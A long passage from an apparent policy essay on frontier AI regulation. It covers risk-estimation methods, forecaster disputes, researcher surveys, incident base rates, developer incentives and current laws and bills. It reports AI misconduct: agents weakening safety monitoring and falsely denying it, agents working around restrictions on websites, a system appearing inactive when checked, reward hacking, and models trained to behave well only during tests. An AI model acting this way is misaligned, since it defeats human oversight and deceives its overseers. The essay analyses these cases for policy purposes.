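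Punishment and damages always require a judgment about a particular developer, but a rule can make that judgment much easier. If the law requires a safety test and a developer skips it, officials can fine it by proving that it ran no test, without showing that its model was dangerous. But if a court makes a developer pay for an attack only because 80% of the models in use are its own, the developer can make the same complaint as the Blue Bus Company.

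## Whether frontier AI has a base rate worth trusting

People who argue from the dangers of frontier AI have no agreed figure comparable to the company's undisputed 80% share of the buses in Blue Bus. Their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe range from almost zero to well over half, partly because they disagree about what to count.

### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in 1876. He asked how likely John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, was to live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to two groups, fifty-year-old Englishmen and people with consumption, which have different death rates. Counting only people who share all of Smith's relevant features would avoid this conflict, but the group shrinks as features are added and can end up containing only Smith.

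Now suppose we want to know the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. We could count past technologies, none of which has done so. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating a probability from a short record, gives

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

when something has happened *k* times in *n* tries. If history contains 200 major technologies, the chance for the next one is 1/202, or about 0.5%. If we count 2,000, it is about 0.05%. The clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if an earlier technology had killed everybody, nobody would be here to count it.

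We could instead count species that have lived alongside a more capable one. Tokson says the extinction rate has risen to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level since humans came to dominate the planet. Biologists often put the historical rate at about one species in a million per year. At those rates, a species now has roughly a 1% to 10% chance of dying out in a century. If we count only other human species, such as the Neanderthals, the figure is 100%, though scientists still debate our role in their extinction.

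A third reference class is earlier frontier models. Suppose developers have released a hundred of them without a catastrophe. Laplace's rule gives about a 1% chance that the next model will cause one, and a 33% chance of at least one catastrophe among the next fifty. Most of that 33% comes from the rule's assumption that, before any releases, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and very little comes from anything the models have done.

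| Reference class | Record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 major technologies | No human extinctions | 0.5% for the next technology |
| Species living alongside humans | Extinctions at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate | 1% to 10% per century |
| Other human species | All extinct | 100% |
| 100 earlier frontier models | No catastrophes | 1% for the next model |

Counting more cases won't tell us which reference class to use. People who think of AI as a tool will look at other tools, and people who think of it as a rival will look at species that met a rival. The first group can object that no species was designed by the one it displaced, and the second that no earlier tool could make its own plans. Choosing a class already assumes an answer to much of what the two groups disagree about.

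### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these classes helps. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right, and that all three fail for the risk of extinction from AI.

Insurers price car insurance by induction from past cases, and they don't much mind if a different reference class would change a driver's estimated risk by 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing a class always involves judgment, and that past events can teach us something about AI in a general way. But they don't think we can use animal extinctions or the industrial revolution to estimate the probability that somebody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

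Deduction requires a theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand how their size relates to their frequency, so they can estimate how often huge ones occur without having seen any. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and politics, and nobody has a comparable theory of those.

That leaves a forecaster's own judgment. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The median AI expert said 3% and the median superforecaster said 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures very close to zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money at stake, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor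 read the reasons they gave and found mostly speculation, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally kill us by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

You might still trust whichever forecaster has the best record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she badly overestimates very rare events. The Brier score measures the squared difference between a forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. If the true probability is *p* and G says 1%, her expected score is worse than F's by (0.01 − *p*)². Only one question in a hundred is affected, and the average gap over all questions is

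0.01³ / 3 ≈ 0.0000003.

Luck affects each score far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion questions to be 95% sure F would come out ahead. They conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events.

That conclusion is too strong. The number is so large partly because F and G answer different questions, nearly all about events that aren't rare. Suppose we ask G about 300 unrelated events, each with a true probability of one in a million. She says 1% every time, and almost certainly none of them happens. By the 3/*n* rule for records with no events, there would be only about a 5% chance of that result if her forecasts were right. So we could detect her error with a few hundred well-chosen questions. The more serious problem is that those questions wouldn't be about AI, and someone who overestimates the chance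 of a shipwreck may not overestimate the chance of a machine takeover.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring systems also encourage high guesses. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so someone unsure between 0% and 2% does better to err on the high side.

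Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. A reader commented that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. Their rule treats the risk as close to zero when choosing a policy, much like the regulator Osimani criticises for ignoring a side effect until somebody proves it. They defend this by saying that people who want to limit others' freedom must justify their numbers. That argument is about who bears the burden of proof, and it would apply even if the true risk were 20%.

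### Whether a rough number is better than none

Tokson wrote his Lawfare essay partly as a reply. He splits the risk into parts and multiplies them, aiming to show that experts aren't inventing their figures. As evidence that an AI's goals may conflict with ours, he cites two systems. Researchers trained one to sort data quickly, and it deleted the data instead. The other learned to appear inactive when researchers were checking on it.

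These precedents do answer the claim that history provides no evidence. But each part of the calculation has its own reference class problem. To estimate how often powerful AI would turn against its makers, we could count laboratory mishaps, employees who betray their employers, or companies that break the law. We have more cases to count than we do for extinction, but people could disagree just as much about which kind to use.

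Katja Grace, who runs a large survey of AI researchers, took up the same objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She argues that governments can't avoid guessing, since a government that hurries a technology along is guessing that the harm will be small. She would rather hear the guesses of thousands of well-informed people than rely on guesses that nobody admits to making. She concedes that the forecasts probably aren't very reliable, and thinks they should usually lead to more careful study of the danger rather than to action based on the exact figures. She, Narayanan and Kapoor would all object to a regulator who copied 5% from a survey into a cost-benefit formula, but she disagrees with the other two about whether the 5% should worry the regulator at all.

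Copying the figure would also be a mistake because cost-benefit analysis needs the probability of disaster *if the government does nothing*, while surveys usually ask for the probability of disaster without specifying what the government does. A researcher may give a low figure because they expect strict regulation, so that figure wouldn't show that regulation is unnecessary. Some forecasters do state their assumptions. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70% chance of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

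Some conclusions hold even when the estimated risk changes a lot. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models developers who either race each other or follow a common rule. If racing has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, the common rule cuts that chance to 5.8%. If racing has a 25% chance, the rule cuts it to 3.8%. The benefit falls from 69 percentage points to 21, but the rule helps in both cases. A regulator deciding only whether to act can therefore use a much rougher estimate than one deciding how much to spend.

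### What surveys of AI researchers measure

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round of Grace's survey. She and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded, a rate of 15%. The researchers asked, in three different wordings, how likely "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

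A median doesn't show how much respondents disagree. For the most broadly worded question, which 1,321 people answered, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, because some researchers gave very high figures. In the earlier example of a $100 billion disaster, a regulator who used the median would test the model and one who used the mean would ban it. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question, so only the top of that range supports Tokson's phrase "majority of experts".

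Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the results, and many critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Grace has a good answer, which is that the invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5%. But if people who have barely considered the subject give the same figure as everyone else, the figure may not reflect much knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), by contrast, found in another survey that the experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least worried. Learning about these ideas may make people worry more, or worried people may be more likely to read about them.

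The format of the question may matter even more. In one study that AI Impacts discusses, researchers first told people about rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates of extinction risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. Grace points out that she knows of only one such result, and that someone who means 0.0001% would be more likely to round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%.

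Estimates also depend on who answers. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Time, 2026), Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also puts the chance that we all die at about 50%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when 241 language models were given the survey's question, nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Those answers are much closer together than human experts' answers, but the models learned from much of the same writing, so their answers are nothing like 241 separate opinions.

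Grace's team surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covered a newer survey, in which more than half of respondents wanted to slow or stop frontier development. A government can learn from this what researchers want but not how large they think the risk is, since somebody could favour a slowdown because of a 1% risk or a 50% one.

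### Being right about the pace of progress

The December 2024 survey also asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI published an AI's solution to such a problem in September 2026.

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd includes his own mistakes, such as predicting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It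 had reached 94% by September.

Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, including one of 40% on FrontierMath when the result was 40.7%. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, admit that their scenario was too fast. They first estimated that measurable progress was about 65% of the pace they predicted, and later raised this to about 75%.

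None of these questions was about people getting hurt, and someone can accurately predict how good AI will be at mathematics but be wrong about whether it will kill anyone. Still, Todd's results weaken one piece of advice from Narayanan and Kapoor, who said that if we trust any estimates of extinction, we should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. The superforecasters have done worse than the experts, at least at predicting the pace of AI.

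The pace can also affect an estimate of catastrophe indirectly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers of an expert panel surveyed in May and June 2026. The question was whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert said 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose a forecaster agrees with both figures and thinks there is a one-in-four chance of rapid progress. Ignoring anything in between, her overall estimate is

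0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

If the events of 2026 persuade her that the chance of rapid progress is 75%, her estimate rises to 8%. She has good reason to make that change if the 2% and the 10% were right to begin with, but Todd's scoring doesn't test either figure.

Those are conditional forecasts, and so are the ones a regulator needs, such as how much the risk would fall if the government required tests. Skill at ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans at ordinary questions, but that they did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now using a strategy game to study forecasts of cause and effect, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference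 it makes, which they can't do with an AI law.

Forecasters could build a more relevant track record by predicting smaller disasters. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups give a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. We will learn something about these forecasts within a few years, but we won't learn which forecaster to believe about extinction.

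### Incidents without a denominator

The frequency of actual misbehaviour might be a better foundation than a forecast, and developers reported many cases in 2026. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its agents, most of them from May or June. According to ABC News, OpenAI then described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents falsely denied having done it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

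In September, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to US Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits. They said the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts had made clear that the most advanced systems pose catastrophic and possibly existential risks.

Nineteen cases don't establish a base rate, because nobody has published how many tasks the agents carried out. The rate would be about two in 10,000 if they did 100,000 tasks, but about two in a million if they did ten million. "Misbehaved" is also a broad term that could cover both breaking into a government portal and filling in the wrong form.

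Developers also don't search equally hard for misbehavior or report it by the same rules. Suppose one company's agents misbehave 25 times, and it finds and publishes 20 of the cases. A rival's agents misbehave 100 times in the same number of tasks, but the rival finds and publishes only two. The published figures make the first company look ten times worse, even though its agents misbehave a quarter as often. Companies that report can also be slow. Fortune reported that in July a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who complained that it took two months for anyone to detect and report it.

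The hardest part is estimating how often catastrophes will happen from incidents like these. Scientists can use small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen because physics connects them. Suppose AI agents cause a hundred incidents a year that each do about $10,000 of damage, and we want to know how often one will do $100 billion of damage. That is ten million times as much, or seven tenfold increases. If incidents become three times rarer with each tenfold increase, we should expect a $100 billion disaster about every 22 years, but if they become ten times rarer, we should expect one every 100,000 years. The hundred small incidents are compatible with both patterns, and nobody knows which one AI follows, or whether it follows any pattern.

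The incidents are more useful as evidence about part of Tokson's calculation. They show that agents sometimes get around restrictions their developers meant them to obey, which used to be studied largely through theory and laboratory tests. They are much weaker evidence about whether an agent could defeat people who were trying to stop it. In the earlier example, where the three estimates gave a combined risk of 1%, doubling the estimate for conflicting goals would raise the combined risk to 2%. The coalition's letter goes from the incidents to a possible threat to humanity without explaining the other steps. The incidents give much better support to its request for independent audits, which could also supply some of the missing numbers.

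### Whether one developer's incidents count against another

Insurers have a method for combining what they know about a class with what they know about one customer. They treat the class average as though it were extra experience that the customer already had. For AI agents, the estimated rate of misbehaviour would be

(*a* + *rk*) / (*n* + *k*),

where *a* is the number of incidents the developer has had in *n* tasks, *r* is the average rate for other developers, and *k* is the number of tasks that average is worth. The more alike developers are, the larger *k* should be.

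Suppose other developers' agents misbehave in two of every 10,000 tasks, and a new company's agents have completed 5,000 tasks without an incident. If developers are very similar, *k* might be 20,000, and the new company's estimated rate is 4/25,000, or 1.6 in 10,000, only slightly below the others' rate. If developers differ a lot, *k* might be 1,000, and the estimate is 0.2/6,000, or about 0.3 in 10,000.

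OpenAI's incidents can count against Anthropic, and Anthropic's against OpenAI, to the extent that they have the same cause. The two companies' cases look fairly similar, since in both the agents often treated a restriction as an obstacle to finishing the job. If rivals with separate staff and models have the same problem, the cause may well be something in how all developers train agents. That would be a good reason for a rule covering all of them but a poor reason to punish a particular company, just as it would be wrong to punish Luis for what his relatives did at the bullring. To estimate *k* properly, a regulator would have to compare many developers that count incidents in the same way, which they don't yet do.

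### Arguments that fit any evidence

Some predictions of catastrophe hardly rely on frequencies at all. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods give AI systems strange preferences that nobody can predict, and that once such systems are more powerful than us, they will kill us as a side effect of getting what they want. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that this theory fits whatever happens, because Yudkowsky and Soares count a model's bad behavior as support and say that a well-behaved model was trained to seem friendly. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, a suspicion that no number of good cookies would dispel. The three run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have an interest in the answer.

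Their complaint is close to the one about sensitivity, since people who would predict doom however models behaved aren't responding to how models behave. Probability theory makes the point more exact. Suppose you give the theory a 10% chance of being true. You think a year of incidents like 2026 was 90% likely if it is true and 60% likely if it is false. After the incidents, your estimate should be

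(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

If the year had passed quietly, it should have fallen to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 3%.

Anyone who cites the incidents as evidence of doom should also have counted the quieter years before them as at least slight evidence against it.

The same test applies to the critics. In November 2025, before the incidents became public, Barnett and colleagues wrote that people "rarely, if ever" catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. That still seems to be true. They also said the most plausible risks were ones already visible in existing systems, such as reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. An agent that dodges a restriction to finish a task is doing something similar. But Yudkowsky and Soares can also say they expected such behaviour. If the incidents were about equally likely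 under both theories, they are little evidence for one over the other, though they should trouble anyone who thought current agents reliably follow instructions.

A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected to the demand that only empirical evidence should count, because a theory can be hard to test and still be true. Other defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares argue that getting weak models to behave well is little evidence about the first model strong enough to overpower us, because we will get only one try at that. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a single decisive moment. They expect many systems of intermediate strength that, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. Developers could learn from the failures of such systems and correct them.

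Much depends on whether that intermediate period will exist and whether dangerous systems would visibly misbehave during it. If they would, we can check the theory's predictions, and a few more years of evidence will be worth having. If they would behave well until they could win, we can learn very little from good behaviour, and waiting for more of it won't help a regulator. But then Yudkowsky and Soares also have no observations to support their near-certainty, and have to rest it on comparisons such as the one between training an AI and biological evolution. Barnett and colleagues think that comparison fails because training adjusts every connection in a network directly, while evolution can change a brain only through its genes.

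A government can regulate frontier AI without taking sides in this argument. The claim that a certain kind of model helps amateurs make pathogens is general evidence too, and a large enough study comparing amateurs with and without such a model could refute it.

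## Whether rules triggered by general evidence reward safer developers

John has to decide whether to buy a ticket to an event at a stadium. If courts rely on bare statistics, and he can see that almost everybody else is climbing the fence, a ticket won't protect him from liability, so he has less reason to buy one. Enoch and colleagues think this effect on behaviour is the real reason for courts to be wary of such evidence. AI developers face a similar decision when they choose how much to spend on safety.

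### Why John wouldn't buy a ticket

The argument comes from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico, who used it in 2001 to explain how criminal courts treat evidence of bad character. Traditionally, prosecutors can't prove a theft by showing that the defendant is the sort of person who steals, although the court may consider his character when it sentences him. Sanchirico argued that this makes sense because trials are meant to give people a reason to obey the law as well as to find the truth. A man's past is often a good guide to what he did, but he can't change it when he is deciding whether to steal a car. If a long record will help convict him whether or not he takes the car, the threat of punishment gives him less reason to leave it alone.

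Enoch and colleagues noticed that John can't change the crowd either. Let *f* be the fine for gatecrashing, *a* the chance that a court fines John if he gatecrashes, and *b* the chance that it fines him if he pays. The law makes buying a ticket worth

(*a* − *b*) × *f*

to him. Suppose the fine is $500 and a ticket costs $20. If 98% of the crowd gatecrash and the court fines everybody who attended, *a* and *b* are both 1 and the ticket saves John nothing. If hardly anybody gatecrashes, the court will clear him whatever he does, and again the ticket saves him nothing. Now suppose the court relies on an attendant who recognises 70% of gatecrashers and wrongly accuses 30% of people who paid. The ticket then saves John 0.4 × $500, or $200 on average, so he buys it. The attendant makes far more mistakes than a court that fines a crowd of gatecrashers, but only the attendant gives John a reason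 to pay.

Sensitivity can therefore matter to a court that doesn't care about knowledge for its own sake. Before the event, John wants to be able to think, "If I buy a ticket, they won't fine me." At his trial, the same condition becomes "If he had bought a ticket, we wouldn't have fined him." This also helps explain why courts accept DNA evidence. A burglar who stays at home won't leave DNA at the scene, while one who goes risks the police finding some.

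The argument has limits, most of which Enoch and colleagues point out themselves. Using character evidence can also encourage good behaviour, because somebody who expects to be in court repeatedly has a reason to keep his record clean. Few people object when a court hears about a motive, even though a motive, like a bad character, exists before the crime. Enoch and colleagues also see no practical reason to distrust statistics in the kinds of case where relying on them does not harm incentives, or where the harm is outweighed. In *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, Enoch and Fisher therefore suggest that whether a court admits statistical evidence should depend on the type of offence.

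### What care is worth to an AI developer

Suppose a restriction on a new model, such as a long delay before release, would cost its developer $500 million. (All numbers here are illustrative.) If the government restricts every frontier model because such models have a bad record, careful and careless developers each lose $500 million, so being careful saves no money. If careful developers instead have a 20% chance of being restricted and careless ones an 80% chance, a careful developer expects to lose $100 million and a careless one $400 million. Being careful then saves an expected $300 million, and a developer that considers only money will spend up to that amount on it.

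| Rule | Expected cost if careful | Expected cost if careless | Value of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict every model | $500 million | $500 million | $0 |
| Restrict models that fail a good test | $100 million | $400 million | $300 million |
| Same, and every developer pays $20 million for the test | $120 million | $420 million | $300 million |
| A lenient test that 90% of careful and 60% of careless developers pass | $50 million | $200 million | $150 million |
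| A narrow power that blocks 1% of careful and 10% of careless developers' models | $5 million | $50 million | $45 million |

The cost of compulsory testing doesn't affect a developer's incentive to be careful, because careful and careless developers both pay it. A legislature can therefore use general evidence to decide who must be tested without weakening that incentive, as long as any restriction depends on the test result. The fixed cost may still keep a small company out of the market.

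The narrow power is very rarely used against careful developers, but it does little to encourage care because it usually isn't used against careless ones either. The incentive to take care depends on how much more often the power is used against careless developers than against careful ones.

The $300 million also rewards anything that helps a developer pass, including things that don't make its model safer. If real safety work would cost $250 million and training the model to behave well only during tests would cost $50 million, a cynical company would choose the second. A restriction based on case-specific evidence therefore rewards safety only to the extent that the evidence accurately reflects how safe the model is.

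### When five companies make up the crowd

One spectator in a thousand has almost no effect on the proportion of gatecrashers, but there are few frontier developers, and one of them can greatly affect the record of the whole class. Imagine that there are five, and that the government will restrict all of them if any one has a serious incident during the year. A careful developer has a 2% chance of an incident and a careless one has a 10% chance. Care reduces a developer's own chance by eight percentage points, but this helps only if none of the other four has an incident. Its value is therefore

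0.08 × (chance that none of the others has an incident) × $500 million.

If the other four are careful, that chance is 0.98⁴, or about 92%, and care is worth about $37 million. Care would be worth $40 million under a rule that restricted only the developer responsible, so the shared punishment hardly weakens the incentive. If the other four are careless, care is worth about $26 million. Care would be worth about seven cents if there were a thousand careful developers instead of five.

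So John's reason for not buying a ticket is a poor basis for predicting how OpenAI or Anthropic would behave under a rule that responds to incidents. But his complaint about fairness still applies. A careful developer with four careless rivals has about a 36% chance of being restricted in a given year, compared with 2% if it were restricted only for its own incidents.

Shared punishment might also lead developers to watch each other, because an accident at one company would lead to restrictions on all of them. They would have a reason to share safety research and to report a reckless competitor. But if the restrictions would hurt the leading company most, a company that was behind might not mind triggering them.

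A rule that covers a whole class of models doesn't reward safeguards if it doesn't respond to developers' behaviour. A law that covers every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation covers the same models whether the past year had no incidents or fifty. A developer can be sure of avoiding the law only by training a smaller model, so the law rewards limiting size. A government may want that if size is what makes models dangerous, but the law doesn't reward a developer that spends the same money on safeguards.

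### Laws already in place

The EU's AI Act starts from general evidence and lets the developer respond with evidence about its own model. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", so it is classed as having systemic risk. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception whose specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the developer has to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to this class, and its developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

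This exception could help a developer whose model turned out weaker than its training suggested. It is less clear how it would help one with a powerful model and excellent safeguards, so the presumption may do little to reward care. That matters less than it would for a ban, because a careful developer would do much of what the Act requires anyway.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. According to AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies*, large developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. A developer is large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Developers can't exempt themselves by showing that their models are safe.

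Once a developer is in the class, though, its own conduct matters. California can fine it up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its published safety framework. This rewards companies that keep their promises, but companies that promise less have fewer ways to violate their frameworks. A careful developer with a detailed framework may run a greater risk of a fine than a careless one with a vague framework, though customers may think better of the careful one.

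The duty to report incidents has a similar weakness if the federal government can use the reports. If an honest report raised the chance of a restriction costing $500 million by one percentage point, it would cost the developer $5 million on average, five times the maximum fine for a single violation. Whistleblower protections help by making concealment harder, but a developer also needs some assurance that honest reporting will count in its favour.

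New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is described in *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump’s Opposition to State-Level Laws* as requiring companies with revenue over $500 million to follow strict protocols against bioweapons and autonomous hacking tools, audit them annually and report incidents promptly. Illinois built on the California and New York laws and, as Fortune (2026) reported, added an independent auditor to check whether developers comply with their own policies. Such audits make violations easier to find, but they don't strengthen weak policies. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

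The federal government relies on a less formal system. In the first week of June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls participation voluntary. But the government issued its order against Fable 5 later that month, so a developer might reasonably wonder what would happen if it refused. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) think a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They also report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

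The order uses classified benchmarks to assess what models can do. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model just to pass, but it also makes it harder for a developer to know which precautions will count. John buys a ticket because he knows it will help, whereas a developer may be unsure whether its safeguards will. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the review will count them, the expected reward for care in the earlier example falls from $300 million to $150 million.

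### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. The bills followed a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan developed part of the draft into the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced with four colleagues in July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte.

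All three current proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues regard the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would leave the evaluations to independent organisations.

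The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The models would have to meet federal standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. If an agent broke into a government portal, only its developer would have to pay for the damage. Liability rewards care directly, although a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

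The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. A safer company would gain nothing from its extra care if CAISI set the same limit for every company, but it would be rewarded if CAISI allowed faster growth for companies with stronger safeguards.

| Law or proposal | Who or what it covers | Main measures | How a developer can respond |
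|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission adds | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Published framework, incident reports | No exemption for a safe model |
| New York's law, from January 2027 | Model makers with revenue above $500 million | Safety protocols, annual audits, incident reports | Show that it followed its protocols |
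| Illinois's law | Developers of large advanced models | Safety protocols, independent audit | Show the auditor that it followed its policies |
| Executive Order 14409 | Frontier models, assessed with classified benchmarks | Voluntary 30-day review | Formally, decline to take part |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Advanced models | Independent evaluation, power to block | Offer a good evaluation of its own model |
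| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Approval before release | Win approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models and their developers | Government testing, federal standards, liability, power to block | Meet the standards |

It matters who does the evaluating, because a developer that can choose its evaluator has a reason to pick one that rarely fails anybody, and evaluators have a reason to become known for that. Under the lenient test in the earlier table, the value of care falls from $300 million to $150 million, even though careful developers are less likely to be restricted by mistake. Government evaluators don't need to attract customers, but they may find it hard to hire enough experts.

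### What evidence would let officials block a model

Under the MONITOR Act, officials wouldn't need to show that a model was dangerous, because the developer would have the burden of persuasion.

The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs also described a separate emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. During that time, officials would have to decide whether to use their strongest power without the testing system meant to inform that decision, relying instead on developers' own tests, incident reports and general evidence.

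Other proposals from 2026 would also let the government block AI models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, which its sponsors unveiled after an "unprecedented" cyber incident. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that combined such a power with a duty of care for AI companies. Whether a company meets a duty of care depends on what it did to prevent harm, so the duty can distinguish between two companies with equally powerful models.

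Anthropic proposed a much stricter test in a confidential draft that Politico published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Registered evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

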